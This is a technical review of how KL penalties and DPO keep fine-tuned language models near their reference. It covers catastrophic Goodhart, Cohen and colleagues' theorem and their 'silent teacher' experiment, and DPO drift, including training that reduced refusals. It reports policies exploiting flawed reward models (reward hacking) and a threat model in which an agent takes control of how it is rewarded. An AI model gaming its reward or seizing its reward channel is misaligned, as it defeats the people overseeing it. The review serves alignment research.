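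|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.020 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 (light) | 5,000 nats | 50,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Other policies do better than this one when the tail is light, but any policy needs a minimum KL divergence to raise the average reward by a given amount. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference, raising its average by 10 standard deviations takes at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a limit on KL divergence also limits the quantity's average, and the possible gain in that average goes to zero as the divergence does.

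If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy, and with it any gain in true reward, goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This part of the proof makes no assumption about how the errors relate to the true reward. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model can produce any distribution over finished texts by generating one token at a time.

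The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of $\exp(U/\beta)$ under the reference is infinite for every $\beta$, so the exact solution described earlier doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum. Where a run ends then depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

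They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They argue informally, imagining a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. At a fixed KL, making the exploits more extreme requires either exploiting less often or giving worse ordinary responses. Once proxy reward is already large, exploiting less often would sacrifice too much of it, so the quality of ordinary responses falls instead.

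### Why light-tailed, independent errors are harmless

If the tails are as thin as a bell curve's, the exact optimum does exist, and its reweighting factor $\exp(U/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(V/\beta)$ and $\exp(X/\beta)$. If the error $X$ is independent of the true reward $V$, $\exp(X/\beta)$ has the same average at every level of $V$ and cancels out of the distribution of $V$. The true reward therefore rises exactly as much as if training had used it directly with the same $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ shrinks.

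The errors still reduce how much true reward a policy gains for a given divergence. If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an optimal policy at 10 nats gains 3.2 units of true reward, compared with 4.5 under a perfect reward model.

Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different results without a KL term. Kwa and colleagues consider sampling from the reference and keeping only responses that score above a cutoff. If the errors are independent, then as the cutoff rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value when the errors are heavy-tailed and grows without limit when they are sufficiently light-tailed.

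### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens and scored those with Starling. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts each looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could hint at a heavy tail, but random strings are not a realistic reference policy.

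Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the study also used an automated search to find token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points on average. A policy that produced only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would have the same divergence and gain far more.

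This is reassuring about those two models at that scale, but it is weak evidence about the far tail. A sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about scores that occur less than once in 16,000 responses, and a KL limit of 10 nats is loose enough to let some of those scores become common. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. In unusual cases, the proxy reward can also look light-tailed when the true reward and the error are both heavy-tailed.

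Real reward models also have a highest possible score, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs. So none of them is strictly heavy-tailed, and the limit of infinite reward at zero divergence never occurs. But a policy can still gain a lot of proxy reward at a small divergence. Suppose that one response in a million gets a score 100 standard deviations too high. A policy that gives such responses 10% of the time gains 10 standard deviations of proxy reward at a KL divergence of about 1.06 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, the same gain would require 50 nats. A hard cap on the reward prevents this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that caps can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

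### Errors that depend on quality

The proof that light-tailed reward errors are harmless also assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are. Earlier experiments found that true reward eventually falls as optimization against a learned reward continues, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

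The paper gives an example in which optimization fails even though the errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of quality. The true reward has standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average get errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these near-average responses, so the average true reward of responses above a cutoff approaches only 1 as the cutoff rises. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.) The average true reward of the exact RLHF optimum also approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks.

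In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that true reward and error are independent. When the two are jointly Gaussian and the true reward varies more than the error, selecting for high proxy scores still raises the true reward without limit, whatever their correlation. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors fall mostly on responses with little true reward. There, the true reward falls towards its minimum, so the result is worse than no optimization. In that construction, a lighter tail makes the fall faster.

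Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They assume true reward has an upper limit. With independent Gaussian errors in the proxy, drawing more samples keeps raising the true reward. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, the benefit levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors the true reward eventually returns to its starting average. If bad answers have the largest error variance, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than choosing at random.

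How soon that happens depends on how different the spreads are. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an approximation for Gaussian scores. If correct answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but wrong answers have the wider spread ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^*$ samples, where

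$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1.25 and 1, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. Best-of-$n$ selection diverges from its base model by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which here is 7 nats. So even without heavy tails, a modest difference in spread could make optimization harmful within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. The crossover could come earlier or later in KL-penalized training, since it isn't best-of-$n$ selection.

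Real reward models did better than this in tests by Gui and colleagues. Four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to problems from two mathematics datasets. When given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported decline. On public data with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. But pools of 256 and 32 answers correspond to divergences of at most 4.5 and 2.5 nats, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger pool sizes.

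### Stricter penalties against a flawed reward

Limiting a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios, partly fixes the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails. The family excludes power laws, but a calculation for the power law in the table suggests a similar result. At the three thresholds, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, so it grows while the KL approaches zero.

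Zhang and colleagues made a reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. Because all runs used $\beta = 1$ and a policy's Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than its KL, some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues agree with Kwa and colleagues that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

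*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* helps establish how much of a policy's proxy reward is real, which a bound on proxy reward alone cannot do. For rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that the gap between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ described earlier. If the reward model's training data comes from the reference policy, this factor is 3.3 for the earlier policy that raised a failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, although the KL is only 0.059 nats.

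KL penalties can still be useful with a poor reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy carrying that much improves on current performance if a KL penalty keeps optimization weak enough.

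### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues start from a different weakness. A developer would ideally anchor the policy to trusted people, but has only a model trained to predict their text. That training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the anchor makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Small values of both do not guarantee that the policy is close to the people, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

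An example with two outcomes is enough to show it. Suppose the people never perform some harmful action, the imitator performs it once in 200 tries, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0.005, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{people}) = \infty.$$

The last divergence is infinite only if the probability that the people would perform the action is exactly zero. If they would perform it once in a billion tries, that divergence is only 0.07 nats, even though the policy performs the action five million times as often as they would. The example therefore shows that the anchor measures distance from the wrong distribution, and that even the divergence from the people's behavior could look harmless.

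A model trained to imitate demonstrators can reasonably leave some probability on actions they would never take, because in a new situation its training data isn't enough to rule those actions out. Random sampling would seldom pick them, but reinforcement learning can find the ones that get high reward and make them common.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes this precise for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could predict what the demonstrators will do next. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights according to how well the programs predict. The theorem applies once something happens that has never happened before but has a short description, such as the first time that the next action would probably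 send an email to the White House. At that point, there is a policy with near-maximal reward and a small total KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the demonstrators were.

The proof pairs every program with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts actions that pursue the reward almost optimally. The twin needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code to describe the event, the reward function, a target level of reward and a search for good plans, so its starting weight is smaller by a factor of at most $2^{\Delta}$. No amount of demonstration data can change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until the event. When the event happens, the twins together still have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator gives at least that much probability to the reward-seeking plan. The total KL divergence from the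 imitator for a policy that follows the plan is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats over its whole future, or about 21 nats if $\Delta$ is 30 bits.

More training data barely helps, because it only reduces the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also imitate the reference faithfully until such an event occurs, which adds no KL divergence, and then use the whole KL allowance at once. Cohen and colleagues treat near-maximal reward as dangerous in itself because they think an agent could secure it permanently only by taking control of how people reward it. This is an assumption of their argument and not part of the theorem.

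The size of $\Delta$ matters a great deal. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to 14.4 bits, less than two bytes of program, and a planner would need far more code than that in any ordinary programming language. At budgets like those of early RLHF, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy can reach near-maximal reward within the KL limit. The bound is only an upper limit on the KL required, so a policy may be able to do it with less, but the proof doesn't show how. The theorem is more relevant to an agent with one long lifetime and a budget in the hundreds or thousands of nats. No real language model is a Solomonoff inductor, which is impossible to compute exactly.

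### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether an ordinary language model can be exploited in a similar way when it serves as the reference. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's side of a conversation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side, with the same Mixtral model as its reference. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

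They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a workable setting. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a hard KL budget into the network. At each token, the policy chose what fraction of its remaining budget to spend, and the software mixed the policy's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match. The total budget was 10 or 20 nats per episode, phased in over the first half of training. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had gained much less reward than the others.

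With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty teacher turn tends to draw an empty reply from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the policy can collect this reward many times in one episode. The first few silent turns used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional empty turn added very little KL divergence. The policy also used some of the budget on a one-time switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change or complete silence, but the policy used nearly all of it trying to stay silent, with moderate success.

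GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less optimization behind it.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

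Cohen and colleagues also trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowed divergence per token. Yet the share of empty teacher turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

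The experiment is good evidence that a simple, bad habit can fit within a KL budget of 10 to 20 nats. It supports the full theory less strongly, as Cohen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The theorem relies on behavior that is simple because it is a plan for maximizing reward, and the teacher's silence was simple for a different reason. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event. The evidence comes from six policies, one base model and a toy reward that favors silence.

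The experiment also does not separate a flawed reference from a flawed reward, since no run used a better reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers would fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so the policy must be more than 10 nats from human behaviour. That seems plausible for classrooms, but Mixtral learned from text that may well include blank templates and broken transcripts, and nobody measured how often those occur. If they are common enough, Mixtral imitated its training text accurately and only the reward was flawed.

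### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If one model gives a harmful action 1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

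If the set contains the true model of the demonstrators, this imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. The policy's divergence from the demonstrators is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrators. The designer can choose settings that keep the true model in the set with probability arbitrarily close to one. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

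Nobody can build this imitator yet. The exact version is as intractable as Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model that approximates it. A collection of separately trained models might serve as the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the collection might not include the explanation that matters. If the models disagree about everything, the imitator can only ask for help. A policy that must stay close to human behaviour may also lose some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

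Two later theoretical papers study related designs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) analyses an imitator that stops when the policies still consistent with its data disagree too much, and bounds both how often it stops under familiar conditions and how far it strays under changed ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that considers a very large negative reward possible, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a run of consistently high rewards, the agent has much to lose from an untested scheme, so it avoids such schemes and can hand control to a safe mentor.

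A reader in an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested the simpler change of applying the KL penalty at several scales, to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. A teacher who never speaks might look far stranger in a summary than one token at a time. The reader noted that this would need testing, since a summary can be strange without being improbable.

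## How far the DPO loss holds the policy to its reference

The results so far concern policies with a small KL divergence, or the exact optimum of an objective that penalizes KL. The DPO loss guarantees neither, because for each record it depends on the policy only through the difference between two log-ratios,

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

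and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$. Policies with the same $\rho$ on every training pair have the same loss, however different they are otherwise.

### Four answers and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the data contain one comparison, between a chosen and a rejected answer. The reference nearly always gives an ordinary answer, but once in a thousand times it gives an odd one that appears nowhere in the data. Training might produce either of the following two policies.

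| | Reference | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Rejected answer | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0 |
| Odd answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999875 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.005 | 6.9 |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

Both policies make the chosen answer four times as probable as the rejected one. The reference gives the two answers equal probability, so $\rho = \ln 4$ for both policies, and their losses are equal for every $\beta$. Yet the nearby policy behaves much like the reference, while the distant one gives the odd answer almost every time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF penalty would subtract 0.0005 from the nearby policy's reward and 0.69 from the distant one's.

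Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the problem to having one equation for two unknowns. Fitting a preference pair fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. While keeping that ratio, both probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, at 0.8 and 0.2 in this example, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

This does not contradict the derivation of DPO, which assumes enough comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO problem has exactly one optimum when the pairs come from a distribution that can produce every response. If labellers had also compared the odd answer with the ordinary one, a single vote for the ordinary answer would have given the distant policy an infinite loss. Fixing the relative probabilities of $K$ answers takes at least $K-1$ comparisons that link them all. Preference datasets often have only one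 comparison per prompt, while the number of possible answers is enormous.

If rewards are bounded, the optimum of the penalized RLHF objective limits how far any response's probability can fall. With one comparison, however, the DPO loss sets no minimum probability for any of the four answers.

### A penalty measured on old answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out which part of such a loss does the anchoring. They expanded it around $\rho = 0$, the value at which training starts. For DPO the expansion is

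$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The linear term favours a wider gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and the squared term penalizes the gap. In the four-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the constant, linear and squared terms are 0.693, −0.069 and 0.002.

Tang and colleagues then show that the gradient of the KL penalty has the same squared form, up to a constant factor, but averages over answers that the current policy produces, whereas DPO averages over the answers in the dataset. A policy that has moved to the odd answer keeps producing it, so a KL penalty would act on it, but DPO's squared term would still compare two answers that the policy now hardly ever gives.

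In a toy example, the reference and the data distribution are each a mixture of three Gaussians, and the policy is the reference shifted sideways. The offline penalty and the KL penalty are both zero when the shift is zero. But the offline penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some of them far away, so gradient descent can lower it without lowering the KL.

Tang and colleagues also logged the offline penalty and the KL while tuning a summarization model on a fixed dataset. With a large $\beta$ the two moved together. With a small $\beta$ the offline penalty grew quickly and tracked the KL only loosely. In the range where they corresponded, the offline penalty ran from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. Both ranges span a factor of 100, but the KL was about ten times larger throughout, so a small absolute change in the offline penalty could accompany a much larger one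 in the KL. The paper describes the variation in KL as ten times more drastic, which is true of the absolute changes but not the proportional ones.

Larger values of $\beta$ gave policies with smaller divergences in these runs. But $\beta$ controlled the divergence only indirectly, and its control was weakest at small values, where the policy had drifted furthest.

### Labels that are always certain

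Even the ratio between the two answers has no limit under DPO if the preference is unanimous. Take one pair in isolation, and let a share $p$ of labellers prefer $y_w$. The expected DPO loss is then lowest at

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, this grows without bound for any $\beta$. In the limit, the optimal policy never gives the rejected answer, even if $\beta$ was set high to keep the policy close to the reference.

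Azar and colleagues identified this failure and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to prevent it. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which in the notation of Tang and colleagues is $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$. Its optimum for the same pair is $\rho = (2p-1)/\beta$. The table gives both optima at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Share preferring $y_w$ | Best $\rho$ under DPO | Best $\rho$ under IPO |
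|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 5 |
| 95% | 29 | 9 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

Tang and colleagues point out that people almost never agree completely, so DPO's logistic loss is reasonably well behaved in practice. But many datasets hold a single label per pair, which makes every recorded preference unanimous. In that case, $\rho$ stays finite because training stops or because the model cannot fit every label.

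Asadi and colleagues argue that the remedy does not require the squared loss, because IPO amounts to training on softened labels, which also work with the logistic loss. If each label is treated as 90% certain, the logistic loss is lowest at $\rho = 22$ when $\beta = 0.1$. But all these losses depend on the policy only through $\rho$. IPO therefore limits how far $\rho$ can move, but it assigns the same loss to the nearby and the distant policy.

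### Replacing the logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence too weakly penalizes a policy for drifting to responses the preference data hardly cover, where the learned reward is mostly guesswork. They add the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes this drift more heavily.

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta\log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. If the RLHF objective penalizes a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, the same derivation gives $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead, which is a one-line change to DPO. The added $z$ hardly matters when the ratio is far below 1, but it dominates when the ratio is large. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answer keeps its reference probability, and the chosen answer's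 implicit reward is higher by 1. A rare chosen answer then becomes about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference with DPO, but only about 9 times as probable with the new reward.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee about true reward for the chi-squared version of DPO. The number of comparisons it requires depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas known guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy training might select. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, a popular alternative, does not provide the same guarantee in general.

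The new loss separates the two policies in the four-answer example. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.559 for the nearby policy and 0.626 for the distant one. But one comparison still gives only one equation, and lowering the distant policy's probability for the rejected answer to 0.0000056 makes the two losses equal again. The guarantee avoids this case because it assumes many pairs sampled from the reference, and the odd answer would appear about once in 500 such pairs. The guarantee also concerns average reward, so it offers little protection against a rare behaviour that barely affects the reward.

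### Where the probability goes in training

The loss permits a policy far from the reference, but training doesn't necessarily produce one. By 2024, several groups had reported that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers often fall during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, also tracked a range of similar responses and found that none became more likely.

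Their answer is the *squeezing effect*. Suppose a training step only pushes the rejected answer down. In a softmax model, every other answer's logit (its score before normalization) then rises in proportion to the probability that answer already has. The likeliest answer gets nearly all the benefit. In the four-answer example, one step of size 1 has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
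| Chosen answer | 1% | 0.39% |
| Rejected answer | 1% | 0.14% |
| Ordinary answer | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Odd answer | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The chosen answer loses more than half its probability although nothing pushed it down. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in simple softmax models, the probability of the rejected answer falls and that of the most likely remaining answer rises. They describe the other patterns as trends: this squeezing is worse when the model is already confident and when the rejected answer is already improbable, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. In real DPO, the loss also pushes the chosen answer up, which makes the behavior more complicated.

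Later work mostly supports this account. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing grows stronger late in training, as the rejected answer becomes improbable. DPO does counteract this by giving each pair's gradient a weight, $1-\sigma(\beta\rho)$, that shrinks as the gap $\rho$ widens, but the weight shrinks slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$ it starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.1 only when $\rho$ is 22, when the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 3.5 billion. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, finds that this weighting is often insufficient for rejected answers that are already unlikely under the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly along directions where the loss curves steeply, and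 proposes an optimizer that avoids those directions.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked the probabilities a small Qwen model assigned to chosen and rejected answers during DPO. The probability of the chosen answers rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. In a separate test, they asked the model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely response out of both sets. The correct responses became more probable, but the omitted response did too.

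In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the total probability of the two responses in each training pair. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a standard preference dataset. Under DPO, the total declined gradually and the KL divergence from the reference grew markedly. They conclude that probability moved to responses outside the data.

That is true by arithmetic but less alarming than it sounds. If a response has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −1 per token, its probability is about $10^{-87}$. A pair of such responses holds almost no probability, so its loss frees almost none for other responses. The fall matters only if similar responses also lose probability. Cho and colleagues think this is likely, and their KL measurement is better evidence of drift than the pair's total probability.

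Some decline in the chosen answers' average log-likelihood is also unavoidable, by a KL argument that *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over samples from the reference equals minus the forward KL, so it is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble its samples. To the extent that they do, any policy that differs from the reference must lower their average log-likelihood, though individual chosen answers can still become more likely.

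If squeezing is the main cause of drift, the distant policy is a poor example of typical drift. Training would push the model towards the answers it already gives most often, making its output less varied and more repetitive, and the odd answer would become rarer. Reverse KL would barely rise, since even a policy that always gives the ordinary answer has a reverse KL of 0.02 nats.

### When refusals turn into compliance

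Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found cases where probability shifted from the chosen answers to worse ones. They call the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood *likelihood displacement*, which is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and take a one-word answer. They fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".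 In other cases, harmless variants became more likely, such as the same word with a space in front.

Squeezing alone can't explain the first result, because it should have raised the probability of "No", which was already the most likely answer. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's geometry. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

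DPO training meant to increase refusals can also reduce them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself and preferred refusals to compliance. When both responses were refusals, as happened for more than 70% of the prompts, a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered the DPO loss as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

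To find the responsible pairs, they used the model's internal states to score how similar the two responses in each pair were. On general preference data, chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, while the number of edits between the two texts did not predict this loss. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses also kept the rates from falling but improved them less.

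This is strong evidence that the implicit anchor can fail on the target behaviour, since the models were trained only to refuse. It is weaker evidence about DPO in general, because the data consisted largely of pairs of near-identical responses, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO has worked well.

### Why training usually stays closer than the loss requires

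*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO optimum gives zero probability to any response that was impossible under the reference. If such a response gained any probability, its log-ratio would be infinite, and so would the loss whenever a labeller rejected it. The paper also proves the converse, that a response possible under the reference stays possible. Both results cover only responses that the preference data can contain, and they assume that each one sometimes wins and sometimes loses. They would not exclude the distant policy, because its odd answer was possible under the reference and never appeared in a comparison. Almost no response is impossible under a softmax model, so the first result, like the KL guarantee about impossible responses, rules out little.

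The starting point probably matters more. If each of the four answers has its own logit and gradient descent on the DPO loss starts at the reference, each step raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. When $\rho$ reaches $\ln 4$, the chosen and rejected answers have probabilities of 0.0199 and 0.0050, and the ratio between the other two is the same as in the reference. This is almost exactly the nearby policy. Both policies have the same loss, so the path from the reference determines which one training reaches.

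That protection weakens with longer training. If the same run continues until $\rho$ is 20, the policy gives the chosen answer 99.6% of the time, at a KL of about 4.6 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss still pushes $\rho$ higher at that point, with a gradient about a quarter of its initial size. The policy's drift therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$, as in RLHF.

Real models don't have a separate logit for each answer, and their shared parameters can help or harm. They carry what the model learns on one prompt over to others, which supplies some of the comparisons that a single prompt lacks. But they also allow training against "Never" to raise the probability of "Yes". Cho and colleagues remark that language models tend to stay closer to their references than small toy networks do, even under aggressive training, though their own DPO run shows that this doesn't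 always hold.

Drawing new pairs from the current policy throughout training addresses the gap more directly, because an odd answer that has become common will show up and get judged. Ren and Sutherland add that rejected answers drawn from the policy are ones it is likely to produce, which weakens the squeezing. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO and PPO-like updates behave similarly when the data match the model's own distribution, but that DPO's updates are more biased when the data cover all responses equally. The simulation treats responses as unrelated, so it leaves out the similarity effects that Razin and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues did take their refusal data from the model's own samples, drawn once before training, and that did not prevent the collapse.

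### Fixing the pair's probability

Asadi and colleagues propose two ways to add the missing equation to the loss. One holds the pair's total probability at its reference value, which in the four-answer example gives the chosen answer 0.016 and the rejected answer 0.004. The other holds the product of the two probabilities at its reference value, which gives 0.02 and 0.005, the same values as in the nearby policy. They prove that under either constraint, the chosen answer ends up above its reference probability and the rejected answer below it.

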